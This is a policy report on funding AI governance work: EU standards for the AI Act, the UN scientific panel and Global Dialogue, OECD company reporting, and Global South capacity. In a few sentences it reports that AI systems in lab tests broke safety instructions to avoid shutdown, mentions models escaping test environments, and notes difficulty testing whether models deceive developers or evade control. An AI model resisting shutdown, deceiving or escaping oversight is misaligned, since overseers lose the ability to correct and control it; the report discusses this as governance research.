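The evidence conflicts on whether industry dominates JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated it. The Commission replied by citing a 2025 questionnaire of JTC 21 members, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

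Both could be right. The questionnaire counted people, and a company that pays an engineer to attend every meeting will probably have more influence than a charity whose expert can spare a day a month. The Commission did not report how many members had answered, and "independent" can describe people with very different interests. Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, for example, is by a JTC 21 member who both leads the group that prepares Norway's input on risk management and advises client companies on the AI Act. Such a person could reasonably be counted as independent or as part of industry.

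Outsiders can't easily check who employs the committee's experts. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not their employer. Its code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's affiliations when they use information from meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the same rules to the committee as to its own expert groups, including declarations that members have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude the AI companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

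That is a good argument against banning company experts but a weak one against naming their employers. The European Ombudsman pointed out in an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the EU's highest court had required public access to finished standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. In November she asked the Commission for more transparency, as announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

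### What one seat costs

Most of the cost of a seat is the expert's time. JTC 21 held thirteen plenary meetings in about its first four and a half years, roughly three a year, and the Copenhagen meeting lasted four days. The working groups also meet between plenaries, and their members have to read and comment on long drafts. A serious participant might need to spend half of the working week on this.

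This estimate is for an expert whom a non-profit employs half-time:

| Item | Basis | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half-time employee | Assumes €90,000 for a full year, including taxes and office costs | €45,000 |
| Travel to three plenaries | Number from JTC 21's record; assumes €1,500 a trip | €4,500 |
| National committee fee | Assumed; fees vary by country | €1,500 |
| Copies of six drafts | DIN's lowest price for the risk management draft, €173.40 each | €1,040 |
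| **Total** | | **€52,040** |

Only the price of the draft is a published figure, and committee members may get their copies free. The expert's salary affects the total far more. If the expert earned twice as much, or worked full-time, the total would rise to about €97,000. Hiring someone with recent experience at a leading AI company might cost a donor even more.

Even the higher figure is well below the $200,000 a year that Coefficient Giving preferred as a minimum for first grants. A funder could reach that minimum by paying one organisation to supply several experts.

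### What philanthropy bought

By the estimate above, Coefficient Giving's $200,000 grant to the AI Standards Lab would pay for at least three half-time seats for a year. The grant announcement names no committee or draft, so it doesn't show whether the Lab contributed to a European standard, an international one or something else.

The funder gave more to researchers in Berkeley. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records $713,000 in February 2024 for developing risk management frameworks and analysing AI standards. It also lists earlier support in April 2022 and a grant for related work to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. The tally of grants for neglected arenas excludes the $713,000 because the recipient is American. Including it would raise spending on standards from $200,000 to $913,000, so the tally understates the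 funder's interest in the subject.

Companies can adopt a framework without waiting for a vote, and a standards committee can borrow from it. But someone on the committee still has to propose the borrowed text, answer objections and persuade national bodies to support it.

The European AI & Society Fund gave ANEC €118,800 over two years, from January 2026, to help it bring in AI technologists to comment on draft standards and take part in the work. The grant also supports ANEC's AI task force and its representation of consumers at JTC 21's plenaries. At €59,400 a year, the grant is slightly more than the estimated cost of one half-time expert.

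The philanthropic grant is small compared with the €1.37 million a year that ANEC receives from the EU, but the EU money has to cover standards for everything from toys to kitchen appliances. If ANEC spent 5% of it (an invented share), or €68,500, on AI, the grant would nearly double its AI budget.

These philanthropic grants total a little over $1 million across several years. The EU gives the four organisations in the earlier table about €4.2 million every year, though that covers all their standards work, not just AI. Public money has therefore done more to keep civil society involved in standards-setting. But a safety funder can't rely on that money for work on catastrophic risk, because none of the four organisations exists for that purpose.

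Donors will struggle to find out what their money achieved. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the participating bodies, so a grantee may be unable to publish the wording it proposed or the committee's response. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC's experts contributed to the quality management standard from the beginning, but doesn't identify what they changed.

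### Progress by late 2026 and the causes of delay

By early December 2026, the Commission had cited one standard in support of the AI Act. This was EN 18286, on quality management, meaning the internal procedures a company uses to make sure that its AI systems comply. Its history shows how long the last stages can take:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | National bodies opened the draft to comments |
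| January 2026 | The draft failed its first vote |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote on the revised text closed |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cited it in the Official Journal |

The first vote fell short on both the number of countries and the population they represented, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). It also produced 1,288 comments for the committee to work through.

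The risk management standard is further behind. Finland's comment period opened on 10 May 2026, and Germany's, for a bilingual version of the draft, closed on 11 November. The quality management standard took just under a year to go from comments to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in late April 2027, about seven months before most of the high-risk rules begin. Passing the first vote would save time, but another failed vote could use up much of those seven months. Standards on logging and cybersecurity were also still drafts in mid-2026.

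A European standard takes about six years on average, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), but the Commission made its first request only about three years before August 2026, when the high-risk rules were originally due to start. The committee began work before legislators had settled the final text of the law.

About a dozen officials reviewed the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. JTC 21 also couldn't simply reuse the international standard on AI management. The subject probably slowed the work too, because engineers have long experience of estimating how often a machine will injure someone, but much less of deciding how much interference with a fundamental right is acceptable. The risk management draft has a separate annex on that problem.

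In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) specified that the group's members should be "already-active experts", so funding a newcomer then would have been too late for that person to join. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the faster process could undermine consensus.

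The Commission has since proposed a law that would cut the average time for a standard to about four years. Shorter timetables would give companies certainty sooner but leave groups with few staff less time to find an expert and prepare comments.

### How far a small grant can go

If an expert funded at around €52,000 a year persuaded JTC 21 to add a useful test to the risk management standard, every company that relied on the standard would have to run that test. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, which suggests that an organisation with modest funding can gain an important position.

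But one expert can't change a standard alone, because other experts have to accept the proposal and enough national bodies have to vote for the draft that contains it. The failed vote on quality management showed that these bodies do reject drafts. A donor might do better to pay for five half-time experts in different countries, at about €260,000 a year, than to send all five to the same working group. They could raise the same concern in their own national committees before the vote. Other things equal, larger countries would be better choices because population affects the result of the vote.

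A more serious problem for a safety funder is that these standards cover the wrong products. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, whereas the code of practice covers the most advanced models. To follow the risk management standard, a recruitment firm that builds on OpenAI's model may ask OpenAI for more information. That could improve OpenAI's documentation, but it would do little to stop a model from escaping a test environment.

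The AI Act lets model makers rely on the code of practice until a harmonised standard for their models exists, so a future committee may rewrite the rules that now matter most to safety funders. That probably won't happen soon, since JTC 21 has yet to finish most of the high-risk standards. Still, an expert who learns the procedures and earns colleagues' trust now would be much more useful when that work begins than one who joins then.

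Catastrophic risks would remain hard to put into a standard. Suppose an accident would kill a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives if its chance is one in 10,000, but only one life if its chance is one in a million. Nobody has the accident records to tell which chance is closer to the truth for an advanced AI model. The Commission also wants tests that give the same result when different people repeat them, but researchers are still working out how to test whether a model would deceive its developers or evade their control.

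Some precautions are easier to standardise because they don't depend on knowing the exact chance of a disaster. A committee could require a developer to restrict access to a model's files, keep records of what its agents do, report incidents and bring in outside testers.

A weak standard could also do harm. Once the Commission cites it, a company that follows it has a legal presumption in its favour, even if the required test misses the danger. Coefficient Giving was cautious about policy work because of this kind of uncertainty over whether the work would help or harm. The risk is a reason to fund experts who can recognise a poor test and argue against it, and to be wary of funding a standard on dangerous capabilities before researchers know how to measure them.

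## The United Nations and the OECD

Neither the UN nor the OECD has written AI rules with the legal weight of a European standard, so their work matters only if governments and companies choose to use it. The UN's main advantage is that nearly every state belongs to it, while the OECD's smaller membership makes agreement easier.

Coefficient Giving has published $2.3 million in grants for work with international organisations. Nearly all of that money went to the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, and to Longview Philanthropy's joint project with the OECD.

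### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to non-military AI, so neither can address autonomous weapons or the use of AI in nuclear command, which some safety funders consider among the most serious dangers.

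The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Every year they must write a report summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The report must be useful to policymakers but may not prescribe policies.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No country may have more than two members, and the United States and China have two each, the same as Germany. The members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

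The Panel members' terms run until February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. However, the General Assembly may decide at a review in 2027 whether the Panel's mandate should continue.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The Panel warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not exist, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The report also covered AI-generated child abuse images, the effects on jobs, and the concentration of computing power in two countries.

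Little of this would surprise AI safety researchers, but the report is more useful to governments that employ none. The Panel found that most countries, including many with advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Officials in those countries can now cite a scientific summary that neither an AI company nor the American or Chinese government wrote.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out that the Panel criticised developers for assessing their own systems, yet relied heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts that came largely from developers or people close to them. They also complained that the Panel presented a broad consensus without showing where its members disagreed, and gave catastrophic risk more attention than existing harms without explaining why.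 Dignum was not opposed to the idea of the Panel, having served on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

Some of these faults may be due to the schedule, which gave 40 experts only four months to settle how to describe their disagreements. The Panel plans a more comprehensive report in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments could filter the Panel's findings. They compared the AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The United Nations says it does not review or approve the AI panel's findings. That should let the scientists write more freely, but it also makes their conclusions easier for a government to disown, because no government has agreed to them.

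### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, academics and campaign groups can take part. *UN AI Governance*, Global Partners Digital's guide for civil society groups, explains that the Dialogue cannot make binding decisions. The co-chairs write a summary, but governments do not negotiate its text, so it carries less political weight than an agreed statement would.

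The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, more than four-fifths of the UN's members attended.

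Recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary included unequal access to AI, the need for infrastructure and skills, human rights and child protection. These are closer to the priorities of rights-based funders and development agencies than to those of safety funders, although "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was also on the agenda.

The second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, should bring governments closer to negotiating. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into the UN's 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both AI bodies. A group that wants governments to acknowledge the risk of losing control of AI could therefore try to influence the text of the understandings.

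The General Assembly gave neither body its own budget. It told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources", which were shrinking. The UN's regular budget for 2026 was $3.45 billion, $270 million less than the year before, and largely followed a proposal to cut almost 19% of staff posts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The Panel's secretariat draws its staff from the UN's digital technology office and two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. Voluntary donors have to fund anything beyond what these offices can spare.

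### The OECD's company reports

The OECD adopted its non-binding principles on AI in 2019. It has since begun collecting reports from AI companies about how they manage risk.

This work began with the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2024 it asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether these organisations applied the code, as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records. The OECD tested its reporting scheme with 20 organisations in ten countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, and launched it in February 2025.

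Companies answer the OECD's questions online, and the OECD publishes the answers in full under each company's name and invites the company to update them every year. The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what companies submit, so a company could describe two days of model testing as "extensive" and the OECD would publish that description.

Reports from nineteen companies appeared in April 2025, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that had promised to take part in the first round. In June 2026 the OECD launched a streamlined second version of the reporting framework, which it said would particularly help small and medium-sized firms (OECD 2026). It planned to include reports submitted by 1 September in its next analysis.

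Taking part seems to have had some value for the companies. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), writing for Brookings, found that the first round had helped companies internally and externally, and participants told the Japanese government much the same. The internal benefit probably comes from gathering the answers. For example, to answer a question about outside testing, someone has to ask each team what testing it arranges, and may discover that a team does none.

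But companies that volunteer for such a scheme may already have better practices than those that don't. A stronger test would compare each company's answers over time. If a developer reported no outside testing in 2025 and regular outside testing in 2026, the scheme might have contributed, but so might the EU's code of practice, which several of the same companies had signed in the meantime.

A donor could pay for the checking that the OECD doesn't do. A researcher could compare each of the first 19 reports with the company's other safety documents and with outside tests. At two weeks per report, this would take about nine months. Journalists and regulators could then see which claims had evidence behind them.

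### How private money gets in

Governments pay for the core budgets of the UN and the OECD. Private donors can support work with either body in several other ways, some of which are much easier to trace than others:

| Route | What the donor pays for | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Think tank that advises delegates | Staff and running costs outside the body | The grant, but seldom the advice |
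| Joint project with the secretariat | Research or drafting with the body's own staff | The grant, but not always the body's share |
| Secondment | The salary of someone who works inside the body | Sometimes only the person's name and job |
| Voluntary contribution | The body's own costs | The donor, and the amount if the body publishes it |

Coefficient Giving approached the UN by funding a think tank, the Simon Institute. A diplomat from a small country may have to cover AI alongside trade, health and several other subjects. A think tank can explain a draft to that diplomat, suggest better wording or arrange a meeting with a scientist. Global Partners Digital lists other ways to contribute, including written submissions and regional consultations before a session.

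Getting access to the Dialogue's organisers can be fairly simple, but getting a government to adopt suggestions is harder. Immediately after the first Dialogue, the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi held a meeting in the same UN complex, where campaigners, academics and company staff heard directly from the co-chairs (Global Network Initiative, *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). Their network had already made submissions to the Dialogue.

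The two public descriptions of the Simon Institute's grant differ slightly. Open Philanthropy wrote that the institute works to reduce global catastrophic risks and protect the interests of present and future generations, while Good Ventures wrote that it promotes cooperation on governing frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Neither description lists a publication, meeting or line in a UN text that the money produced. Such omissions are common with general support, but they leave outsiders unable to judge the grant by its results.

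Coefficient Giving could privately ask the institute which passages it proposed for the founding resolution or later UN texts, and then ask a few delegates whether they remember where the wording came from. Diplomats may not want to credit a think tank publicly, so confidential interviews would be better evidence than a published list of successes.

For the OECD, Coefficient Giving chose the Longview project, a joint project on policies to reduce existential risks. The OECD's own staff can take a proposal to officials from member governments through its regular committees, with the organisation's reputation behind it. An outside group would have to find and persuade those officials by itself.

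In its announcement, Open Philanthropy doesn't name any paper or policy that came out of the project or state how much of the money the OECD received. The Hiroshima reporting scheme can't be counted as a result of the project, because the G7 requested it. The €720,000 grant was large enough to expect something public in return. Assuming a policy analyst costs €150,000 a year, it would pay for nearly five years of one analyst's work.

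Joint projects may also let donors influence the OECD's agenda. If a donor pays for research on existential risk, OECD staff may spend time on a subject that member governments didn't choose. That is easier to defend if the donor publishes the agreement, OECD staff control the conclusions, and governments remain free to ignore those conclusions.

An employer can lend a member of staff to an international body and keep paying the salary, an arrangement called a secondment. A foundation could therefore fund a university to second an expert in testing AI models to the UN, which would be especially useful while the UN is cutting posts. But an expert who expects to return to the university, or to ask the same foundation for another grant, may hesitate to offend either institution.

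Tucker and colleagues noted that the Panel's list of donors does not separate money from in-kind support, which can include staff. The list therefore doesn't show whether any donor has supplied staff.

The General Assembly invited governments, companies and foundations to help pay for the Panel and the Dialogue, including travel for participants from developing countries, and specified that these contributions should be public. The Panel's report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. According to Tucker and colleagues, the report gives no amounts or conditions.

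The UN's climate secretariat shows that fuller disclosure is possible. The UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) lists every contribution received by the end of August. Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $12.05 million, nearly twice as much as Germany, the largest government donor. Four private foundations together provided about half of the fund's $37 million. A private donor can evidently become very important to part of a UN body's work, and publishing the amounts lets people see when this happens.

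The AI panel has more reason to be careful, because it assesses an industry that made some of its potential donors rich. A gift from one of Anthropic's co-founders would create a conflict of interest. Tucker and colleagues proposed pooling donations so that nobody could link a finding to a particular donor. Coefficient Giving could contribute to such a pool without controlling what the panel wrote, though some governments might still object to its money.

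Donors can also avoid the problem by paying for independent research that diplomats are free to use or ignore. For example, Good Ventures funded a Carnegie Endowment project led by Matt Sheehan on international AI governance and the companies that build frontier models.

### What supporters hope for

The usual argument for the UN is that people should have a say in rules that affect them. Global Partners Digital argues that the frameworks from the G7, the OECD and similar groups apply to only a few states. It adds that people in the Global South are among the most exposed to harm from AI and have had the least influence over those frameworks. At the launch of the Panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres promised a Dialogue "with every nation at the same table" (United Nations, 2026).

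Broad membership could also make restrictions harder to evade. If only the G7 agreed to restrict a dangerous kind of AI training, a company could move the work to a country outside the group. Governments that had helped write the restriction would probably be more willing to enforce it. Few countries can currently host the most advanced training, so this argument will matter more if the necessary computing power spreads.

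Shared evidence could help even if governments never agree on rules, because governments that accept the same facts about a model can at least debate what to do with it. The Tech Policy Press essay *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* proposes linking the Panel to the international network of government institutes that work on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. This would also help reduce the Panel's dependence on evidence from companies.

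Supporters with longer horizons see the UN's work as preparation for a treaty. Governments that refuse to negotiate today might change their minds after a serious accident, and they would then need agreed facts and diplomats who already understood the subject. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this happening in the next decade, and that a think tank's preparation would then raise the chance of a good treaty by one percentage point. A grant for that preparation would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing about a good treaty. For a funder that thinks such a treaty could prevent a catastrophe, that may be worth $1 million or more. But both percentages are guesses, and years without a serious accident would provide little evidence to correct them.

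### What critics expect instead

The UN has moved slowly compared with AI development. Governments approved the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the Panel published its preliminary report 21 months later. The Panel cites a study that found leading systems can complete certain software tasks whose length has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks became 8 to 38 times as long while the UN set up the Panel and waited for its first findings.

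Governments took 17 months after the Compact to appoint the Panel's members, who then published their report in less than five months. Future reports won't have to wait for similar negotiations unless the General Assembly reopens the Panel's mandate in 2027.

Some critics consider the Panel redundant. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, argued that UNESCO and the ITU already covered the same issues. The UN replies that no existing body was both global and devoted entirely to the science of AI. The two agencies supply some of the Panel's secretariat, which keeps the cost of the overlap low.

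American opposition is a more serious obstacle. Inquirer Plus reported that a US representative objected to how the UN had selected the Panel's members and said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies." The Panel can't make rules, so it posed very little threat to US authority. But the Panel cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, so any agreement on advanced AI without US participation would miss most of the industry.

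US opposition is only partial. The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus in August 2025, and two of the Panel's members are listed under the United States. The common understandings that governments are supposed to reach in 2027 need broad agreement, so Washington could still block or weaken them.

Governments are also discussing AI governance outside the UN and the OECD. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, according to Brookings. Talks under France's G7 presidency that summer covered supply chains and sharing information about AI incidents, and France also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Small groups can often agree faster, but the United States and China may end up leading separate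 ones, which would make a forum that includes both more valuable and harder to run.

### How an OECD definition became law

The definition of an AI system is a useful test of these arguments, because an OECD text with no legal force ended up in an enforceable law. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques. Such a list can include ordinary statistical software while missing whatever researchers invent next. The OECD revised its own definition in November 2023. EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act the following month, and the final law uses nearly the same wording. The UN's Panel used much of it again in 2026:

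| | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 | UN Panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Machine system |
| What it does | Infers from input how to generate outputs | Infers from input how to generate outputs | Infers from inputs how to generate outputs |
| Examples of outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | The same four, plus actions |
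| What varies | Autonomy and adaptiveness | Autonomy and adaptiveness | Autonomy and adaptiveness |

The wording affects which products are regulated. Payroll software that multiplies hours by an hourly rate follows a rule that a person wrote, so it falls outside the EU's definition. The definition does cover software that learns from past hiring decisions how to rank applicants, and the maker of that software may face the Act's high-risk rules. The OECD could not have imposed those duties, but the EU can fine companies that ignore them. The OECD's lack of enforcement power is therefore a weaker objection when a government that has such power is ready to borrow the text.

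Timing also mattered more than speed. The OECD took four years to revise its 2019 definition, but it finished while European legislators could still use the result.

The OECD's definition of AI offers less support for the argument that rules need universal membership. A group of mostly rich countries wrote it, and most of the world's governments had no vote, yet its text now influences law in Europe and the vocabulary of a UN body.

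This example also can't show what would happen to a text that Washington rejected, because the United States is a member of the OECD and had accepted the revised definition. An OECD proposal to make companies test a model or delay its release would probably meet far more resistance than a definition of AI, which burdens them little by comparison. The EU might also have settled on similar wording without the OECD's help, since its negotiators wanted a definition compatible with those of other countries.

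Incident reporting could be a better investment for a safety funder. The EU already requires the makers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and the G7 countries have discussed sharing information about such incidents. A small project could help the OECD and national regulators agree on what a company must report when a model escapes a test environment. That would make it harder for a company to report an escape to the EU but leave it out of a report to Japan. Coefficient Giving could also evaluate such a project more easily than general support, by checking whether any regulator had adopted the wording.

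## AI governance capacity in the Global South

Nearly every country has a vote on AI at the UN, but many governments have few people who can judge what they are voting on. Governance capacity means the people, money and equipment a country needs to make and apply AI rules. Coefficient Giving has funded very little of it in the Global South. Development agencies and other foundations have announced far larger sums, though most of that money is for using AI rather than governing it.

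### What capacity consists of

A health ministry that wants to buy a chatbot to advise pregnant women needs trained officials to question the supplier before signing the contract. If the chatbot later gives dangerous advice, a regulator needs a budget and staff to investigate. Local researchers can find out how women in rural clinics use it, and someone has to test it in the languages those women speak. When governments negotiate common rules for such products, the country also needs a delegate who can follow the technical arguments.

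A company's own tests may be a poor substitute for local ones. Leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English but more than 60% of the time in Yoruba, a West African language, according to Gates Foundation figures in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world’s venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). A voice assistant that did well in English tests could incorrectly transcribe much of what a patient in Ibadan said in Yoruba.

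A national AI strategy is one rough indicator of a government's capacity. In 2024, 59% of UN members (about 114 countries) had none, as did 84% of the least developed countries, according to the UN (2025). Many governments that had a strategy had no clear plan for carrying it out.

The UN also sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity". Countries in the lowest tier have weak infrastructure, little expertise in government and usually no strategy. Those one tier up have some computing power in universities, a few pilot projects and enough knowledge to take part effectively in international talks. The scale mixes the ability to use AI with the ability to govern it, so a government could improve on most criteria by building a data centre and training programmers, without hiring anyone to investigate complaints.

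### Kenya, Ghana and India

Kenya and Ghana receive help from AI for Development (AI4D), a programme that the British government funds with Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public agency that supports research in poorer countries. In Kenya, AI4D pays for a policy hub that serves East Africa and for a university laboratory. Its grantees also helped draft the national AI strategy, according to *AI for Development* (2025), the annual review of the programme by the British foreign ministry (FCDO).

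American foundations support Kenyan organisations too. Ford Foundation's *Core support to Building Trust, Safety and Inclusion in Governance* (2025) records $3 million over two years to the Institute of Public Finance Kenya for a programme on governance during rapid technological change. That is almost half of Coefficient Giving's strict tally for all the neglected arenas, though the programme covers more than AI. Gates Foundation's *Qhala Trust* (2026) records $50,000 to a Nairobi organisation to strengthen national coordination on responsible AI in African countries. The grant lasted one month, which is enough time to hold a meeting or write a short report but not to build a permanent team.

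Ghana has the Responsible AI Lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology. The lab's principal investigator contributed to the national AI strategy and receives separate British funding for policy work. Much of the lab's other work is on applications. Seventeen of its researchers are developing aids for disabled people, such as an AI-enabled wheelchair. A €1.03 million grant from the French embassy covers AI in farming, health, energy and education as well as responsible AI.

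Funding for AI applications can still help with governance. The lab has recorded English speakers from across Ghana reading the same three scripts. A developer could use the recordings to build a better speech recogniser, and a regulator could use them to check whether a product on sale fails for some accents.

India has far more equipment. By February 2026 its government had provided more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and promised another 20,000 within weeks, according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations*. Testing a model usually takes far fewer chips than training one, so a small part of this stock could support a serious testing team. But someone still has to hire the testers and give them access to the models, and Indian companies and universities want the chips for building products. The government also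 chose light-touch rules in its November 2025 guidelines.

Donors' records show the researchers in these countries much more clearly than the regulators, because governments usually pay for regulators themselves.

### What the main donors pay for

Donors use the label "responsible AI" for several kinds of work. These include using AI in development, such as building an app that advises farmers, and governance, such as deciding who compensates farmers when the app's advice ruins a crop. Neither example is work on catastrophic risk.

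Sorted this way, the main sources of money look like this:

| Source | Amount | Mainly for | Governance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4D, second phase | £63.6 million, 2024–29 | Research, university labs and applications | Two of six planned outputs |
| Current AI | $400 million, announced in 2025 | Public-interest AI, especially datasets | Indirect |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | Over $75 million in 2025 | Use of AI by charities and public institutions | Some, including support for the UN |
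| Ford grant in Kenya | $3 million, 2025–27 | Governance during technological change | Probably large, but not all about AI |
| Gates grant in Kenya | $50,000 in 2026 | Coordination on responsible AI | Part or all |
| Proposed UN fund | $1–3 billion | Skills, computing power, data and models | National strategies and cooperation |

None of these sources has catastrophic risk as its main purpose.

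AI4D gives the most detail about its governance work. Two of its six outputs concern policy. One helps local researchers get their evidence into laws and policies, and the other funds research on AI governance and AI's social effects. The remaining four cover datasets, university labs, new applications and the expansion of successful ones. The two policy outputs carry 46% of the weight in the British review's scoring. If spending followed the same pattern, which it may not, about £29 million would go to governance over five years. That would be several times the funding Coefficient Giving has published for all the neglected arenas.

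In its first year, AI4D counted 11 new policies or regulations that drew on its evidence. It also counted 67 times when someone sought an African institution's expertise, against a target of 20. These numbers measure activity better than influence, because a grantee's comments could count as informing a policy even if they changed very little. The FCDO's own programme managers also led the review. The only two peer-reviewed articles recorded under the governance research output were about AI in farming and healthcare.

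A better test is whether countries improve on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which AI4D has chosen as a measure of its policy work. The results take about two years to collect, so the FCDO didn't expect to report any until its 2026/27 review. The index isn't fully independent of the programme, because IDRC supports both.

By April 2025, one year into the second phase, the UK had paid out about £6.5 million of its £53 million share. A slow start is normal for a five-year programme, but later payments are less certain. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, reported that the ministry had cut its bilateral aid to Africa by 56% from the 2024/25 level. The ministry allocated £70 million to its technology directorate for the three years from April 2026, but Vota couldn't confirm that AI4D's money comes from that allocation. If it does, and if the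 ministry spends the remaining £46.5 million evenly over the remaining four years, AI4D will take half of the directorate's budget.

The programme's totals are easy to confuse. At the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, the UK government announced an £80 million partnership with funders including Canada, the Gates Foundation and the United States, whose aid agency, USAID, has since left. IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* lists CAD 20 million for an earlier phase with Sweden's aid agency, from 2020 to 2025, and more than CAD 100 million for the current phase. The larger figure includes CAD 41.6 million for expansion into Asia, according to IDRC. That larger figure probably covers much of the same money as the £63.6 million, so adding the two would count most of it twice.

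One part of AI4D, the African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace, comes closer to safety funders' concerns. The UK government announced it in October 2025. The University of Cape Town hosts the hub, which trains students and policymakers. The same announcement included £2.75 million towards research on which AI tools help people in poorer countries. That research could stop a ministry from buying a useless product, but it has little to do with whether an advanced model is dangerous. FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* describes another British programme, which pays for using AI to speed up scientific discovery.

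Current AI is a foundation launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Google and Salesforce are among its main corporate backers, according to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back 400 million foundation* (2025). Martin Tisné, who runs the AI Collaborative and was France's envoy for public interest AI, expected many of its projects to create public datasets because he thought data was scarcer than computing power. Datasets in neglected languages would help local developers and could also help local testers. Backers announced $400 million at the launch, but that figure isn't comparable with AI4D's, which records payments, and Current AI's work isn't limited to the Global South.

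The McGovern Foundation made 149 grants in 13 countries in 2025, averaging about $500,000 each. *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (Cheney, 2025) lists recipients such as Digital Green, which offers AI-based advice to small farmers, and Direct Relief, which uses machine learning to forecast needs for medical aid. One grant helped the UN's digital office design centres that could narrow the gap in AI capacity between countries.

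### A capacity fund at the UN

The UN has been discussing a much larger source of money since September 2024. That month, an advisory body recommended a global AI fund and a network for training and sharing expertise, according to IISD's *Secretary-General’s Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. In July 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres outlined a fund that would start with $1–3 billion in voluntary contributions. Over two to four years, it would help a group of countries move from the lowest tier to the next.

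Governance could take up a small part of a $3 billion fund. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island countries. If a unit of AI specialists in each government cost $500,000 a year (an invented figure), all 92 units would cost $184 million over four years, or about 6% of the fund. Computing power and data could easily use up the rest.

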